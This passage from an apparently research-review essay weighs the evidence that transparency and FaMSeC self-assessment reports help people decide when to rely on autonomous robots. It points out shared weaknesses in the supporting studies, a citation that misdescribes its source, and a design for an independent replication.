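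The average benefit of transparency is less certain than the 2022 review by Van de Merwe and colleagues suggests. They looked at which experiments reported improvements, because the statistics were too inconsistent to combine. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined the results of ten studies to estimate an average effect and its uncertainty, and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help in some tasks and not in others, but this uncertainty is a reason not to assume that a display that worked in one experiment will work in the next.

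### Simple tasks and a single research group

Simple tasks are a good place to start. In a grid world, researchers can assign reports at random, repeat the same map and change one thing at a time. Jiang and colleagues showed every participant the same recorded robot run until they intervened, so differences in when they did so had to come from the participants. In the field, hardware faults and the position of a single barrier can affect a whole mission. If people did not use reports sensibly in a simple game, there would also be little reason to expect them to do so in a collapsed building.

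Similar findings from different tasks are also some evidence that reports help. The delivery experiment and the driving game both found better outcomes with reports and at most a small increase in trust. The driving game charged participants for steering by hand, but this can't explain the delivery result, because nobody could steer the truck. Carry-over between conditions can't explain it either, because each participant in the delivery experiment saw only one kind of display.

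But the two experiments also share several possible weaknesses. Both recruited paid workers from the same website, used FaMSeC reports and lacked a difficulty rating from a third party. Both came from the University of Colorado Boulder, and Conlon and colleagues thank Israelsen, who ran the delivery experiment, for reviewing their paper and discussing human-subject studies. Such help is normal and probably improved the work, but it means the second experiment was not a fully independent check on the first.

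Shared weaknesses can greatly increase the chance that two experiments are both misleading. If each has a 20% chance of giving a misleading result and the causes are independent, the chance that both mislead is 4%. If half of each experiment's risk comes from a weakness they share, the chance is about 11%. A second similar finding still strengthens the evidence, but by less than it appears to.

All the human studies of FaMSeC reports described so far, including the physical trials, come from the research programme that developed the method. Its researchers also designed the tests and wrote the summaries of the results. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that fully validating the reports with users was beyond the scope of their 2025 article. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, from the same line of work, repeats the argument that self-assessment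 can calibrate operators, but its abstract presents only computational results, which add no evidence about operators.

Other researchers' descriptions of these experiments also need checking. Jiang and colleagues cite *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* as evidence that novices ignored a robot's confidence levels. The symposium paper on the same 155 participants describes no comparison between novices and experts, and it found that participants tended to follow the robot's reports, even inaccurate ones.

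Other groups' experiments on confidence in advice, such as Wang and colleagues' building search, provide some independent support for the general idea that people can use such information. They do not show that people can use a FaMSeC forecast to decide whether a robot should start.

To test that claim, another group would have to repeat the comparison with its own robot and planner, in an environment that the robot's model describes imperfectly. The group could start in simulation, where it could afford 200 participants, and run the world on one set of rules while generating the reports from a slightly wrong set. If correct delegation and correct refusal both improved, neither the Colorado team's software nor a perfect match between model and world could explain the result.
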